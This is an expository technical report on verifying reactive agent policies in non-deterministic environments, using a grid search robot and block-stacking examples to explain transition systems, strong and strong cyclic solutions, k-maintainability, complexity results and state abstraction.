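# Verifying reactive agent policies in non-deterministic environments by state and action abstraction

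## An agent that plans a few steps at a time from what it observes

A reactive agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses a short sequence of actions, and carries them out. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the actions. Verifying the policy means establishing, before the agent is deployed, that it will bring the agent to its goal from every possible starting situation, however the surroundings respond. A designer who skips this check may discover a flaw only once the agent is running, which can be expensive, or fatal in a rescue operation.

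### The missing person

*Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016) gives the standard example in this line of work. A robot searches a grid of n by n cells for a missing person. Some cells contain obstacles, and the robot does not know which, but there is always a route to the person. The robot can see only along its own row and column, and it has no memory. Its policy is to go to the farthest reachable point it can see, repeating this until it sees the person, and then to go to the person.

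Take n = 3, write (3,1) for the cell in row 3 and column 1, and start the robot at (1,1). It sees this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | robot | free | obstacle |
| Row 2 | free | unseen | unseen |
| Row 3 | free | unseen | unseen |

The farthest point in view is (3,1), two steps away, so the robot moves through (2,1) to (3,1). What happens next depends on the unseen cells, and Saribatur and Eiter drew three possible layouts. In the first, the robot looks along row 3 from (3,1) and finds the person. In the second, it sees no one from (3,1), and the farthest point in view is the corner it has just left. It goes back to (1,1), sees what it saw at the start, and moves back and forth between the two corners forever. In the third, row 3 is open and empty, so (3,3) and (1,1) are equally far away and the policy permits either. If the robot goes to (3,3), it sees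 the person. If it goes back to (1,1), it may make the same choice the next time. The policy therefore fails in the second layout and may fail in the third. Sarıbatur (2019) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Abstraction for Reasoning about Agent Behavior with Answer Set Programming*, that the robot cannot tell the three layouts apart at the start because they look identical to it.

The example is small enough to work out by hand. The person is in one of the four unseen cells, and each of the other three is either free or occupied by an obstacle. That makes 32 layouts, of which 26 leave the person reachable. Following the policy through each of them gives:

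| Person's cell | Layouts | Always found | Depends on the choice at (3,1) | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,2) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (3,3) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (2,3) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| (2,2) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 26 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

In the last row of cases, the robot passes right beside (2,2) on every trip, but what it might notice there makes no difference, because in the 2016 model it finishes each plan before it decides again. A year later Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, let the agent break off a plan when the goal comes within reach, and remarked that the earlier model had left this out. With that change, the robot spots anyone in view along row 2 as it passes (2,1), and it always finds the person in 24 of the 26 layouts. In one of the other two, the outcome still depends on the choice at (3,1).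 In the second, the person is at (3,3) behind an obstacle at (3,2), row 2 is open, and the robot shuttles past the opening forever.

A policy that succeeds in 24 of 26 layouts still does not count as working here. Ordinary testing could easily pass it, because someone who tried five of the layouts at random would miss both failing ones about 65 percent of the time.

### States, plans, policies and runs

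Reasoning about such cases requires a precise model. The notation below is essentially that of *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2018).

A transition system has four parts:

- a finite set S of states;
- a set S₀ of initial states, which is a subset of S;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function Φ, which takes a state s and an action a and returns the set Φ(s, a) of states that may come next.

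A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In the search example, it includes the positions of the robot and the person and the contents of every cell, even cells the robot has never seen. If Φ(s, a) is empty, the agent cannot carry out action a in state s. For example, the robot cannot move into an obstacle.

If Φ(s, a) contains more than one state, the action is non-deterministic in s, and the model attaches no probabilities to the possible outcomes. For example, a gripper may or may not hold on to a cup. The search robot's moves are deterministic, because once the layout is fixed, a move to a free neighbouring cell has exactly one result. The uncertainty in that example lies in the initial state. S₀ contains all the layouts in which the robot might find itself, and the policy has to cope with each of them. Saribatur observes in *Reactive Policies in Dynamic Environments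 for Action Languages* that the two kinds of uncertainty can look much the same to the agent, because an agent that sees only part of its environment cannot be sure which state its action will lead to, even if the environment is deterministic.

A plan is a finite sequence of actions σ = a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Σ is the set of plans, and Σ(s) is the set of plans that the agent can execute from s. Φ extends from single actions to plans by applying a₁ to s, then a₂ to every state that may result, and so on. Φ_Σ(s, σ) is the set of states the agent may be in after aₙ.

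A policy is a function P that assigns to each state s a set P(s) of plans from Σ(s). The agent may execute any plan in the set. Formally, P takes the whole state as its input, but a policy that uses only what the agent observes must return the same plans for any two states that look the same to the agent. So P returns the single plan "go to (2,1), go to (3,1)" for the robot's first decision in all 26 layouts. When the robot stands at (3,1) with row 3 open and empty, P returns two plans, one for each of the far corners. This choice between plans is a second source of branching, which comes from the policy rather than the environment.

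A run of the policy is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which s₀ belongs to S₀ and each later state sᵢ₊₁ belongs to Φ_Σ(sᵢ, σ) for some plan σ in P(sᵢ). The sequence omits the states in the middle of a plan. The policy works if every run from every initial state reaches a goal state, a condition written AF goal. In the third layout, one run takes the robot through (1,1), (3,1), (3,3) and then to the person, who must be at (2,3) because it is the only previously hidden cell visible from (3,3). Another run alternates between (1,1) and (3,1) forever. This run counts as a failure because the model has no probabilities, even though a robot that tossed a fair coin at (3,1) would eventually go the right way with probability one.

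### Checking a policy and looking for one

Saribatur and Eiter take the policy as given and examine what it can and cannot do, whereas planning research has mostly looked for ways to find a course of action that is sure to succeed. The strictest form, conformant planning, requires one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every initial state and through every outcome. The search example has no such sequence, because the robot must pass through (2,2) to reach a person at (3,3) when (3,2) contains an obstacle, and in other layouts the obstacle is at (2,2). A complete plan would have to branch on what the robot sees and cover every layout in advance. Saribatur cites earlier results on the difficulty of planning. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the actions are deterministic and the initial state is known, which means roughly that it can require memory that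 grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. For conformant planning in which the agent observes nothing, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory can grow exponentially.

Designers use reactive policies to avoid this. The policy sets a nearby target, such as the farthest visible point, and a planner only has to find a short route there. By the time the agent needs its next target, it has learned more about its surroundings. Saribatur and Eiter's scheme allows two extremes. An agent whose policy is "pick some action" acts immediately without planning. If the first and only target is the final goal, the planner must solve the entire problem at the outset, which brings back the original difficulty. Policies of practical interest lie in between, and they can fail even when every short plan succeeds. In the grid, the robot can reach every corner it sets out for while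 its search as a whole makes no progress.

Checking a policy is a more modest task than constructing one. The 2017 paper considers environments that change on their own, such as a supermarket where the person the agent is looking for keeps walking around. An agent can't guarantee that it will catch someone who never stops, so the goal is to succeed whenever the environment leaves it undisturbed for k steps. In a supermarket of 5 by 9 cells, a policy of walking the aisles in order meets this goal with k = 9. Saribatur and colleagues proved that checking a given policy against such a goal is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether any suitable policy exists is NExpTime-complete. NExpTime contains PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger. They also argued for starting from an existing policy because, if the check fails, an engineer would usually rather make a small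 repair than replace the whole design.

The easier question is PSPACE-complete and therefore still hard, which is why the methods in the next two paragraphs matter.

### Model checking and abstraction

Model checking is an automatic verification method developed for programs and hardware. An engineer describes the system as a transition system containing all its possible behaviours and states the property it should have. A tool then searches for a run that violates the property and reports any it finds as a counterexample. If it has covered every possibility without finding one, the property holds. The method suits systems that interact continually with their surroundings, such as a robot with a reactive policy. The main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with every additional yes-or-no fact about the world, such as whether a cell contains an obstacle. For an n by n grid,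 Saribatur and Eiter put the state space of the search problem at more than 2 to the power n × n. That is 512 for a 3 by 3 grid and over 10¹⁹ for an 8 by 8 grid.

Abstraction reduces the number by deliberately discarding detail. In Sarıbatur's example, someone planning a trip from Vienna to Naples needs to know that there is a flight, but not the colour of the aircraft. In a transition system, a group of states becomes a single abstract state with every transition that any member of the group has. Each run of the original system then has a counterpart in the smaller one. If the grouping also keeps goal states separate from the rest, and the policy always gives the agent a next step, then the original system has no failing runs if the smaller one has none. The 26 layouts are natural candidates for one group, since the robot cannot tell them apart and begins in the same way in all of them.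 However, the abstract system may combine transitions from different members of a group into a run that is impossible in the original. A failure found in the abstract system may therefore be a false alarm, so somebody has to check it against the original.

### Where the approach came from

The work grew out of research on action languages, which are formal notations for stating what actions do. A description might state that moving to a cell puts the robot there, that any cell the robot has occupied counts as visited, and that the robot otherwise stays where it is. Such statements define a transition system. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced the first action language, called A, in 1993, and others followed. These languages had no ready way to express a policy that sets targets and calls a planner, and therefore no way to check one. *Reactive Policy Checking for Action Languages*,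 Saribatur's 2016 outline of her thesis project, proposed combining action languages with model checking techniques to make this possible.

The 2016 paper with Eiter gave a formal account of such policies, and the 2017 paper, written with Chitta Baral of Arizona State University, extended it to environments that change by themselves. Both papers group states only under conditions meant to preserve the policy's behaviour. The 2018 paper uses coarser groupings, at the risk of false alarms. It also groups plans, and builds the smaller system from a description in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. According to Saribatur and Eiter, nobody had previously used this kind of abstraction in answer set programming or in the action languages built on it.

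## What counts as reaching the goal, and what a direct check costs

The success condition, AF goal, is written in temporal logic, a notation for properties of systems that change over time. A means "on every run from a given state", and F means "at some point along the run". A policy works if AF goal is true at every state in S₀. In the search example, the goal is that the robot and the person are in the same cell.

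AF goal is false whenever no policy could complete the task, such as when obstacles wall the person off. The example therefore admits only layouts with a route to the person. Saribatur and Eiter suggested in 2016 that one could instead require success only where some plan for reaching the goal exists, though this check might take more computation.

### Dead ends and loops

A run that never reaches the goal either stops or continues forever. If it stops, the agent is in a dead end, a non-goal state in which the policy has no executable plan. If it continues forever, it must revisit some state, because S is finite.

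The search robot never meets a dead end, because there is always a route to the person, so the robot always has a free cell next to it and a farthest point to go to. A small change to the policy can create a dead end. Saribatur and Eiter also mention a robot that remembers where it has been and goes to the farthest unvisited point in view. Suppose this robot starts at (1,1) as before, goes to (3,1), and finds an obstacle at (3,2). It has already visited all of column 1 and can see nothing else, so it has no target and gets stuck. The robot without a memory would go back to (1,1) and begin to loop. The robot with a memory cannot loop, because every plan reduces the finite number of unvisited cells.

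A checking tool can treat both failures alike if the engineer adds a step from each state where the agent has halted back to that same state. A dead end then becomes a loop of length one. Without this step, a tool that examines only infinite runs would miss dead ends.

A repeated state proves that the policy can fail. The policy depends only on the current state, so it may return the same plan on the second visit as on the first, and the environment may respond in the same way. The agent can then repeat the same loop forever. Until a state repeats, a run that has not reached the goal does not prove that the policy can fail, because the next plan might reach the goal. For example, the robot begins with the run (1,1), (3,1) in all 26 layouts, including the 12 in which it always finds the person. In the second layout, the robot sees no one from (3,1) and turns back, so the run (1,1), (3,1),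 (1,1) proves after two plans that the policy can fail.

A run containing |S| + 1 states, where |S| is the number of states in S, must contain one of them twice, so a search for failing runs never has to go beyond that length. Saribatur and Eiter use this bound in their 2018 paper. Often a much shorter search is enough. Once the layout is fixed, only the robot's position changes, and in a 3 by 3 grid the robot can be in at most eight cells without having found the person. After eight unsuccessful plans, it has made a decision in the same cell twice. If a policy works, no run can repeat a state before reaching the goal, so every run reaches it in fewer than |S| plans.

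### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Planning researchers have names for different degrees of success. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, described three kinds of solution and built a planner, MBP, that searches for each. Their solutions are called plans, but they assign actions to states, so this report calls them policies. Baral, Eiter and Zhao (2005), in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning*, define the three kinds using a graph of all the states the agent can reach by following the policy, with an arrow for each possible step. A terminal state has no outgoing arrows.

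- A policy is a weak solution if from every initial state some path leads to a terminal state in which the goal holds. In temporal logic this is EF goal, where E means "there is a run".
- A policy is a strong solution if the graph has no cycles and the goal holds in every terminal state. This is AF goal.
- A policy is a strong cyclic solution if from every state in the graph some path leads to a terminal state, and the goal holds in all terminal states. This is AG EF goal, where G means "at every point along the run".

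A strong solution is the same thing as a policy that works, because the definition rules out loops and dead ends. The three layouts from the search example come out as follows, if the robot stops when it reaches the person:

| Layout | What the robot does | Weak | Strong (AF goal) | Strong cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: the person is in view from (3,1) | Goes to (3,1), then to the person | yes | yes | yes |
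| Second: no one is in view from (3,1), and the farthest point is (1,1) | Moves between (1,1) and (3,1) forever | no | no | no |
| Third: row 3 is open and empty, and the person is at (2,3) | From (3,1), goes back to (1,1) or on to (3,3) and then to the person | yes | no | yes |

Across all 26 layouts, the policy is a strong solution in 12 and a strong cyclic one in 14.

Some tasks have no strong solution. In an example from Baral and colleagues' 2005 paper, an agent starts in state b and wants to reach e. Action x takes it from b to c, and from c either to e or back to b. The only other action, y, takes it from b or c to a dead end. Repeating x is a strong cyclic solution, and it is the best available. Nebel and Mattmüller's lecture course *AI Planning* (2014) gives two everyday cases: hitting a coconut that may not break, and building a house of cards that may collapse. Requiring AF goal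 for such tasks rules out every policy, including the sensible ones.

### What a fairness assumption adds

Strong and strong cyclic solutions differ only in which infinite runs must reach the goal, as Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2022) prove in *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic"). They call an infinite run fair if every state that occurs infinitely often in it is followed infinitely often by each of its possible successors. Any run that stops also counts as fair. A policy is a strong cyclic solution exactly when all its fair runs reach the goal.

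To prove this, suppose a fair run continues forever without reaching the goal. Some state recurs infinitely often, and by fairness so do its successors, their successors, and so on. None of these is a goal state, so the agent cannot reach the goal from any of them, and the policy is not strong cyclic. Conversely, if the agent can get into a state from which no path leads to the goal, every run that continues from there fails, including the fair ones.

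In the third layout, the only run that never reaches the goal is unfair, because it never goes from (3,1) to (3,3). The policy therefore fails AF goal in this layout but passes if one assumes its choices are fair.

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the robot's software, because the branching comes from a tie between two equally distant corners. If the software tosses a coin at (3,1), the chance that the robot has not gone to (3,3) after ten visits is about one in a thousand. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) notes that, in general, strong cyclic policies correspond to reaching the goal with probability one. But if the software takes the first corner in a list and (1,1) comes first, the robot will never go to (3,3). AF goal holds only if the policy succeeds however the software breaks ties. Fairness also doesn't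 guarantee a deadline. Nebel and Mattmüller point out that executions have no finite upper bound when an agent may have to revisit states, which is a serious drawback in a rescue.

The fairness assumption does not apply to the hidden layout. An engineer might mistakenly model the robot's view from (3,1) as a fair non-deterministic outcome, so that the person may or may not be visible there on each trip. In this model, the robot is certain to see the person after enough trips. In the real second layout, the obstacles stay where they are and every trip gives the same view. The mistake is easy to make when grouping states that look alike to the robot, because a fixed but unknown fact then looks like an outcome that could change from one visit to the next.

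Some tasks contain both kinds of uncertainty. A gripper that occasionally drops a cup will probably succeed if the agent keeps trying, while a door under someone else's control may stay shut. Rodriguez and colleagues let the modeller assume fairness for chosen actions and make it conditional on other actions. Each assumption has the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. If a run uses an action from A infinitely often in some state, and actions from B only finitely often, each possible outcome of that action in that state must occur infinitely often. The policy must reach the goal on every run that satisfies the assumptions.

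### Reaching the goal when the environment pauses

AF goal is also too demanding when the environment can change by itself. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (2008), Baral, Eiter and colleagues consider a customer service department that tries to keep its inbox empty. Customers may send messages faster than the staff can answer them, so even the requirement that the inbox always eventually become empty again fails, however hard the staff work. It also fails if they never answer a message, so it cannot distinguish diligent staff from idle ones.

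Baral and colleagues proposed k-maintainability instead. An agent k-maintains a goal if it reaches the goal within k steps whenever the environment leaves it alone for that long. To test a policy for this property, one proceeds as follows:

1. Collect all the states that can arise from the initial states when the agent follows the policy and the environment interferes at will.
2. From each of these states, follow the policy for up to k steps while the environment does nothing.
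3. Check that every resulting sequence contains a goal state.

If the environment interrupts the agent, the agent ends up in another of the states collected in the first step, and the guarantee applies again from there. The whole condition means that, at every moment, either the environment interferes within the next k steps or the agent reaches the goal within them.

Saribatur and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sliding door. The agent starts in the top left corner of a small grid and wants to reach the top right corner. It moves right when it can, and otherwise up or down. The door slides up and down between the second and third columns. If the door moves whenever the agent moves, it can always block the agent's row, so AF goal is false. If the door stays in the top row, the agent goes right, down, right and up, reaching the goal in four steps, so the policy 4-maintains the goal.

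The 2008 paper has a larger example with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. The environment puts objects into the first buffer, and the agent moves them to the second and processes them. The goal is to empty the first buffer, but this may never happen because the environment can insert a new object each time the agent moves one. In the worst case, both buffers are full and the agent needs six undisturbed actions to reach the goal: three to process the objects in the second buffer and three to move the others across. It needs nine to empty both buffers.

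In the 5 by 9 supermarket, k = 9 is enough even if the person stops as far from the agent as possible. Each of the nine steps is a whole plan that may move the agent several cells, so the person may have to stand still for longer than nine single moves.

A pause does not help an agent that has reached a dead end. In another example from 2008, the agent can go from b through c and d to the goal h in three steps. If the environment can divert it from c to f and from f to g, where it has no available action, then no policy k-maintains the goal for any k. Adding an action that leads from g to f or h restores the guarantee with k = 3. A pause is also useless if the agent can reach its goal only with the environment's help, for example when someone else has to open a door.

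If the environment never acts, the new condition reduces to AF goal. Baral and colleagues observed in 2005 that finding a strong solution is the special case of maintainability, for some finite k, in which the environment has no actions.

### Why checking is hard and finding a policy is harder

A program can check each of these conditions without much computation if all the states and transitions are listed. To check AF goal, it searches the graph for a cycle or a terminal state outside the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Even finding a policy is manageable. Baral and colleagues' 2005 methods find weak and strong solutions in linear time, and strong cyclic ones in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions.

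The check is difficult because the descriptions are compact. A description with m yes-or-no facts can define 2^m states, and a failing run may be exponentially long before it repeats a state.

Saribatur and Eiter showed in 2016 that the check still needs only polynomial memory. A procedure can guess a failing run one step at a time, storing the current state and a counter. At each step it guesses a plan and an outcome, confirms that the policy and the environment allow them, checks that the new state is not a goal state, and discards the old state. When the counter reaches 2^m, the run must have repeated a state, and the procedure reports a failure. A state takes m bits and the counter takes m + 1. By Savitch's theorem, a procedure that uses guesses and polynomial memory can be replaced by one that uses polynomial memory and no guesses, so the problem is in PSPACE, although the check may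 still take exponential time.

Saribatur and colleagues use a similar argument to show that checking k-maintainability is PSPACE-complete. The check is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE because a state can record the entire memory of a computation and each action can carry out one step. The agent then reaches its goal exactly when the computation ends successfully. The check is this hard even when the policy is simple and the actions are deterministic.

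Finding a policy is harder than checking one because the designer has to fill in a table that may have an entry for each of the 2^m states, whereas a checker can forget each state after leaving it. The problem is in NEXPTIME because one can guess a complete table in exponential time and then check it in polynomial space. To show that it is as hard as any problem in that class, Saribatur and colleagues translated the computations of a special kind of Turing machine into policy design problems, in which the policy determines some of the machine's choices and the environment determines the others. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete even for k = 1. These results assume that the policy offers only polynomially many plans in each state, all of polynomial length. For policies that choose one action at a time, Baral and colleagues showed in 2008 that constructing a k-maintaining policy is EXPTIME-complete,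 so it requires exponential time in the worst case.

A check can be easier than the worst case. Saribatur and colleagues note that the complexity falls if the states that may arise are easy to recognise and k is at most polynomial. It also falls if grouping leaves exponentially fewer states.

The search robot is one of the easier cases because its surroundings do not change. In an n by n grid, it can make at most n² − 1 decisions before it finds the person or repeats a position, which is 63 decisions for n = 8. This makes it quick to confirm that the robot fails in a given layout, but it is still hard to find such a layout or show that none exists.

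For n = 8, there are 2 to the power n², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, arrangements of obstacles. A program that checked a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. The possible positions of the robot and the person multiply the number of states by roughly a thousand, including layouts in which the person is unreachable. For n = 64, the number of obstacle arrangements has 1,234 digits.

A solver can rule out many arrangements together instead of checking them one by one. In 2018, Saribatur and Eiter used one to search directly for a failing run in a logic program that described the robot and its policy. In their preliminary results, the search ran out of time or memory on large grids, such as n = 64. More sophisticated policies reached the limit sooner. They do not report running times for smaller grids, so the experiment does not show where the limit lies for this policy. The limit is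 much lower for some grid problems. They note that when the task is to number the cells along a path without loops, the straightforward method finds no solution in five hours for n = 10.

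## Grouping states

An engineer groups states by choosing an abstraction function h, which assigns each state s to an abstract state h(s), also written ŝ. Each state therefore belongs to exactly one group. An abstract state is initial if at least one of its members is in S₀.

### Four ways to form the groups

The engineer can group states by what the agent observes. In 2016, Saribatur and Eiter did this for the search robot by adding a third truth value, "unknown", for facts about cells outside its view. A fact cannot be unknown while the robot can see the cell concerned. At the start, all 26 layouts of the 3 by 3 example belong to one group. When the robot arrives at (3,1), they separate into five:

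| What the robot sees along row 3 | Layouts |
|---|---|
| The person at (3,2) | 8 |
| The person at (3,3) | 4 |
| An obstacle at (3,2) | 7 |
| A free cell at (3,2) and an obstacle at (3,3) | 3 |
| Two free cells and no person | 4 |

The reduction in states grows quickly with the size of the grid. Until the person comes into view, what the robot sees depends only on its own cell and how far it can see in each of the four directions. There are therefore at most (n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6)² different views, or 14,400 for n = 8, compared with more than 10¹⁹ states.

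The current view does not include what the robot saw earlier. If the robot finds an obstacle at (3,2) and returns to (1,1), its abstract state again contains all 26 layouts, although only 7 of them have that obstacle. Sarıbatur also considers finer groups that keep earlier observations, including those the robot makes in the middle of a plan. The state must then record what the robot has seen, because h depends only on the state. If each cell may be free, blocked or unknown, an 8 by 8 grid allows 3⁶⁴ such records, more than the 2⁶⁴ arrangements of obstacles, though many of these records can never arise.

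Grouping by observation does not help with an agent that sees everything, since no two states look the same to it. The engineer can instead drop facts and group the states that differ only in those facts. For example, the logic program that Saribatur and Eiter wrote for the search in 2018 records which cells the robot has visited, using one fact per cell, and the engineer can drop all of these facts.

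Merging objects or values keeps every kind of fact but makes it less precise. The 2018 paper merges the cells of the grid into four regions by mapping the cell (X, Y) to

(⌈X/(n/2)⌉, ⌈Y/(n/2)⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. For n = 8, rows 1 to 4 become 1 and rows 5 to 8 become 2, and likewise for columns. A robot at (3,6) is then simply in region (1,2), the north-east. Its 64 possible positions become 4. If the engineer maps obstacles in the same way, a region counts as containing an obstacle when any of its cells does, and the 2⁶⁴ arrangements of obstacles fall into 16 groups. A region can contain both the robot and an obstacle, although a cell cannot, so the rules that describe the grid need rewriting. Saribatur and Eiter also merge numbers: they replace the distance to the farthest point by a single bit that records whether it is at least n/2.

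Finally, the engineer can choose predicates, which are statements that are true or false in each state, and group the states that match on all of them. With k predicates there are at most 2^k groups. This is the most general method, because "the robot is in the north-east" is a predicate, and so is each fact kept when others are dropped. It is hard to choose predicates that suit the policy, but some methods for neural policies choose them automatically.

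### Stacks of blocks

Saribatur and Eiter's 2016 paper has an example in which a few predicates are enough to group the states. Four labelled blocks stand on a table in one or more stacks, and the agent's policy has two phases. In phase 1, the agent repeatedly moves the top block of one of the highest stacks to the table. Phase 2 begins when every block is directly on the table, and the agent then stacks them one at a time into a single tower.

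The policy uses the heights of the stacks and ignores the labels. An abstract state can therefore be a list ⟨b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄⟩, where bᵢ is the number of stacks that contain i blocks:

| Stacks | Abstract state | Arrangements of the labelled blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | ⟨0, 0, 0, 1⟩ | 24 |
| One of three and a single block | ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩ | 24 |
| Two of two | ⟨0, 2, 0, 0⟩ | 12 |
| One of two and two single blocks | ⟨2, 1, 0, 0⟩ | 12 |
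| Four single blocks | ⟨4, 0, 0, 0⟩ | 1 |
| Total | 5 abstract states | 73 |

The four blocks can be written in a row in 24 orders, and cutting the row into stacks of the required heights gives an arrangement in the group. The position of a stack on the table does not matter, so the number of arrangements is 24 divided by the number of ways to swap stacks of equal height. This divisor is 2 for the two stacks of two, 2 for the two single blocks, and 24 for the four single blocks.

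The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the number of arrangements for other numbers of blocks in *A000262 Number of "sets of lists"*. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements, which fall into only 42 groups.

The state has to include the phase as well as the heights, because the heights alone do not fully determine what the agent does. With a stack of three and a single block, the agent takes a block off the stack in phase 1 but adds the single block to the stack in phase 2. Saribatur and Eiter's abstract system has seven states: three for phase 1, one with all the blocks on the table, and three for phase 2. From every initial state, the agent completes the tower in at most five moves.

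### The same plans throughout a group

In 2017, Saribatur and colleagues made this requirement explicit. For every state s, they require

P(s) = P(h(s)).

Since h(s) is a group of states, the right-hand side makes sense only if the policy returns the same set of plans for every state in it. That is, if h(d) = h(e), then P(d) = P(e). An engineer who knows the abstract state then knows which plans the agent may execute next. The same plan may still have different outcomes within the group. For example, the robot goes to (3,1) in all 26 layouts, but sees one of five views there depending on the layout.

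Of the four methods, only grouping by observation satisfies the condition by construction, and only for a policy that depends on nothing but the current observations:

| Method | When the policy returns the same plans throughout each group |
|---|---|
| Same observations | Always, if the policy uses only what the agent currently observes |
| Dropped facts | If the policy does not depend on the dropped facts, even indirectly |
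| Merged objects or values | If the policy treats the merged objects or values alike |
| Chosen predicates | If the predicates determine which plans the policy returns |

Dropping the record of visited cells is harmless for the robot without a memory, but it violates the condition for the robot that goes to the farthest unvisited point, because two states that differ only in whether that robot has visited (3,1) can require different plans. A policy can also depend on a detail indirectly, which is easier to overlook. Sarıbatur lists what the search policy uses: the robot's location, the farthest points from it, and whether the robot has detected the person. The farthest points depend on the obstacles in view, so an engineer cannot drop the obstacles either, even though they are not on the list.

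The four regions break the condition even in an empty grid. When n = 4 and the person is out of sight, the farthest visible point from (1,2) is (4,2), three steps south, and the farthest from (2,1) is (2,4), three steps east. Both starting cells are in the north-west region, but one plan leads to the south-west and the other to the north-east. Saribatur and Eiter encountered the same problem in 2018, when the robot crossed from the north-west to the north-east in an abstract run, although the policy would have kept it in the north-west in the matching original state.

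The blocks example satisfies the condition only if the plans refer to blocks by position. In the group of states with a stack of three and a single block, "Move the top block of the highest stack to the table" is the same plan in every state, but "Move block A to the table" is not, because another block may be on top of it. Saribatur and Eiter note that an engineer who describes states by new predicates also has to define new actions to match.

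A grouping can satisfy the same-plans condition and still be too coarse, because it may mix goal states with non-goal states. Suppose the agent has to build the tower in alphabetical order. The abstract state ⟨0, 0, 0, 1⟩ then contains one tower that meets the goal and 23 that do not. The four regions also mix the two kinds of state. In an 8 by 8 grid, there are 256 ways to place the robot and the person in the north-west region, and they share a cell in only 16 of them. Sarıbatur therefore requires that any target the policy sets for a group be true in either all or none of the states in each group, and requires the same of the main goal. For the search, the engineer can keep a separate fact recording whether the robot has caught the person.

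### When the environment moves out of sight

Grouping states by observation is not enough when the environment can change by itself. In the supermarket example, suppose the agent has looked down one aisle, found it empty and walked on to the next. The first aisle is now out of sight, so the abstract state that matches the current view includes states in which the person is in that aisle. These states are possible only if the person has moved.

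The difference matters because k-maintainability guarantees success only while the environment does not interfere with the agent. If abstract states contained only the current view, an abstract run could place a stationary person in an aisle the agent had already searched. This could happen any number of times, so no value of k would be large enough.

Saribatur and colleagues solve the problem by using a pair ⟨ŝ, θ̂⟩ as the abstract state. The first part, ŝ, contains all the states that are indistinguishable to the policy, as before. The second part, θ̂, is the inferred state. It contains only those members of ŝ that remain possible given the previous inferred state and whether the environment has moved. The two parts are the same at the start. After each plan, there are three cases:

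- If the person stood still, the cells that the agent has already searched remain ruled out.
- If the person moved, θ̂ includes every place they could have reached in the time the agent took.
- If the person is now in view, θ̂ and ŝ are the same again.

Two environment actions, "did nothing" and "did something", are enough for this purpose. The policy still chooses its plans from ŝ alone, so the agent does not need to know whether the person moved. The inferred state is for whoever is checking the policy.

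Including inferred states makes the abstract system larger, since the same ŝ can occur with several of them. An original state can also belong to more than one inferred state, because what one can infer depends on how the agent got there. The function for inferred states therefore assigns each original state a set of groups instead of a single group.

### When grouping lowers the worst-case cost

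Grouping often helps in practice, but Saribatur and colleagues showed that the check remains PSPACE-complete in general. A grouping may still leave exponentially many abstract states. For example, dropping half of 100 yes-or-no facts may leave 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Each step can also become harder to compute, because a program must find a suitable state in the group before it can determine where a plan may lead.

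The worst-case cost falls if the compression is exponential. By this, Saribatur and colleagues mean that the numbers of equalized states (the groups ŝ) and inferred states are at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of original states. For a description with m yes-or-no facts, this means that the number of groups may grow only in proportion to m. A program can then write out the whole abstract system and check it as follows:

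1. For each pair of abstract states, ask whether an action can lead from a member of the first to a member of the second.
2. For each abstract state, ask whether the goal holds in all its members.
3. Use the answers to draw the graph of abstract states, and search it for a failing run.

The third step takes polynomial time. The questions in the first two steps may be hard, because a group can have exponentially many members. One such question from the search is whether there is a layout in which the robot goes from (1,1) to (3,1) and finds row 3 open and empty. This question is in NP, which means that a program can quickly verify a "yes" answer given the right evidence, in this case a layout.

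The resulting complexity class, Θ₂ᵖ, contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to an NP oracle. An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. This result applies when a program can quickly compute the original transitions and determine which states belong to a group. Otherwise, the program needs a stronger oracle.

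A logarithmic number of calls is enough, even though there are many more questions, because no question depends on the answer to another. The program first uses binary search to find how many answers are "yes". It then makes one more call, in which the oracle looks for that many questions with evidence for a "yes" to each, and for a failing run in the graph that these answers produce. The other answers must be "no".

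Exponential compression reduces the complexity of finding a policy even more. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete without compression, but Saribatur and colleagues proved that with it, finding a policy for the abstract system is in the same complexity class as checking one, because the policy is then a short table that the oracle can guess in a single call.

In one example of such compression, a logic program may use many auxiliary facts to express which states are allowed, even when the number of allowed states is only polynomial. These facts then account for nearly all the combinations, and the engineer can drop them.

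Grouping the stacks of blocks does not meet the condition. For 19 blocks there are 490 groups, but the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrangements is about 64, and the number of groups eventually outgrows every polynomial. Grouping the search robot's states by its current view does not strictly meet the condition either, because the number of views grows roughly as n⁶ and the logarithm of the number of states roughly as n². But n⁶ is a polynomial, so the abstract system remains small enough to write out, and the same procedure works.

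## Treating a whole plan as one step

Grouping states leaves fewer to examine. The function Φ_Σ shortens the check further by mapping the state in which the agent chooses a plan directly to the states in which the plan may end. For example, the search robot's trip from (1,1) to (3,1) is a single transition that skips (2,1).

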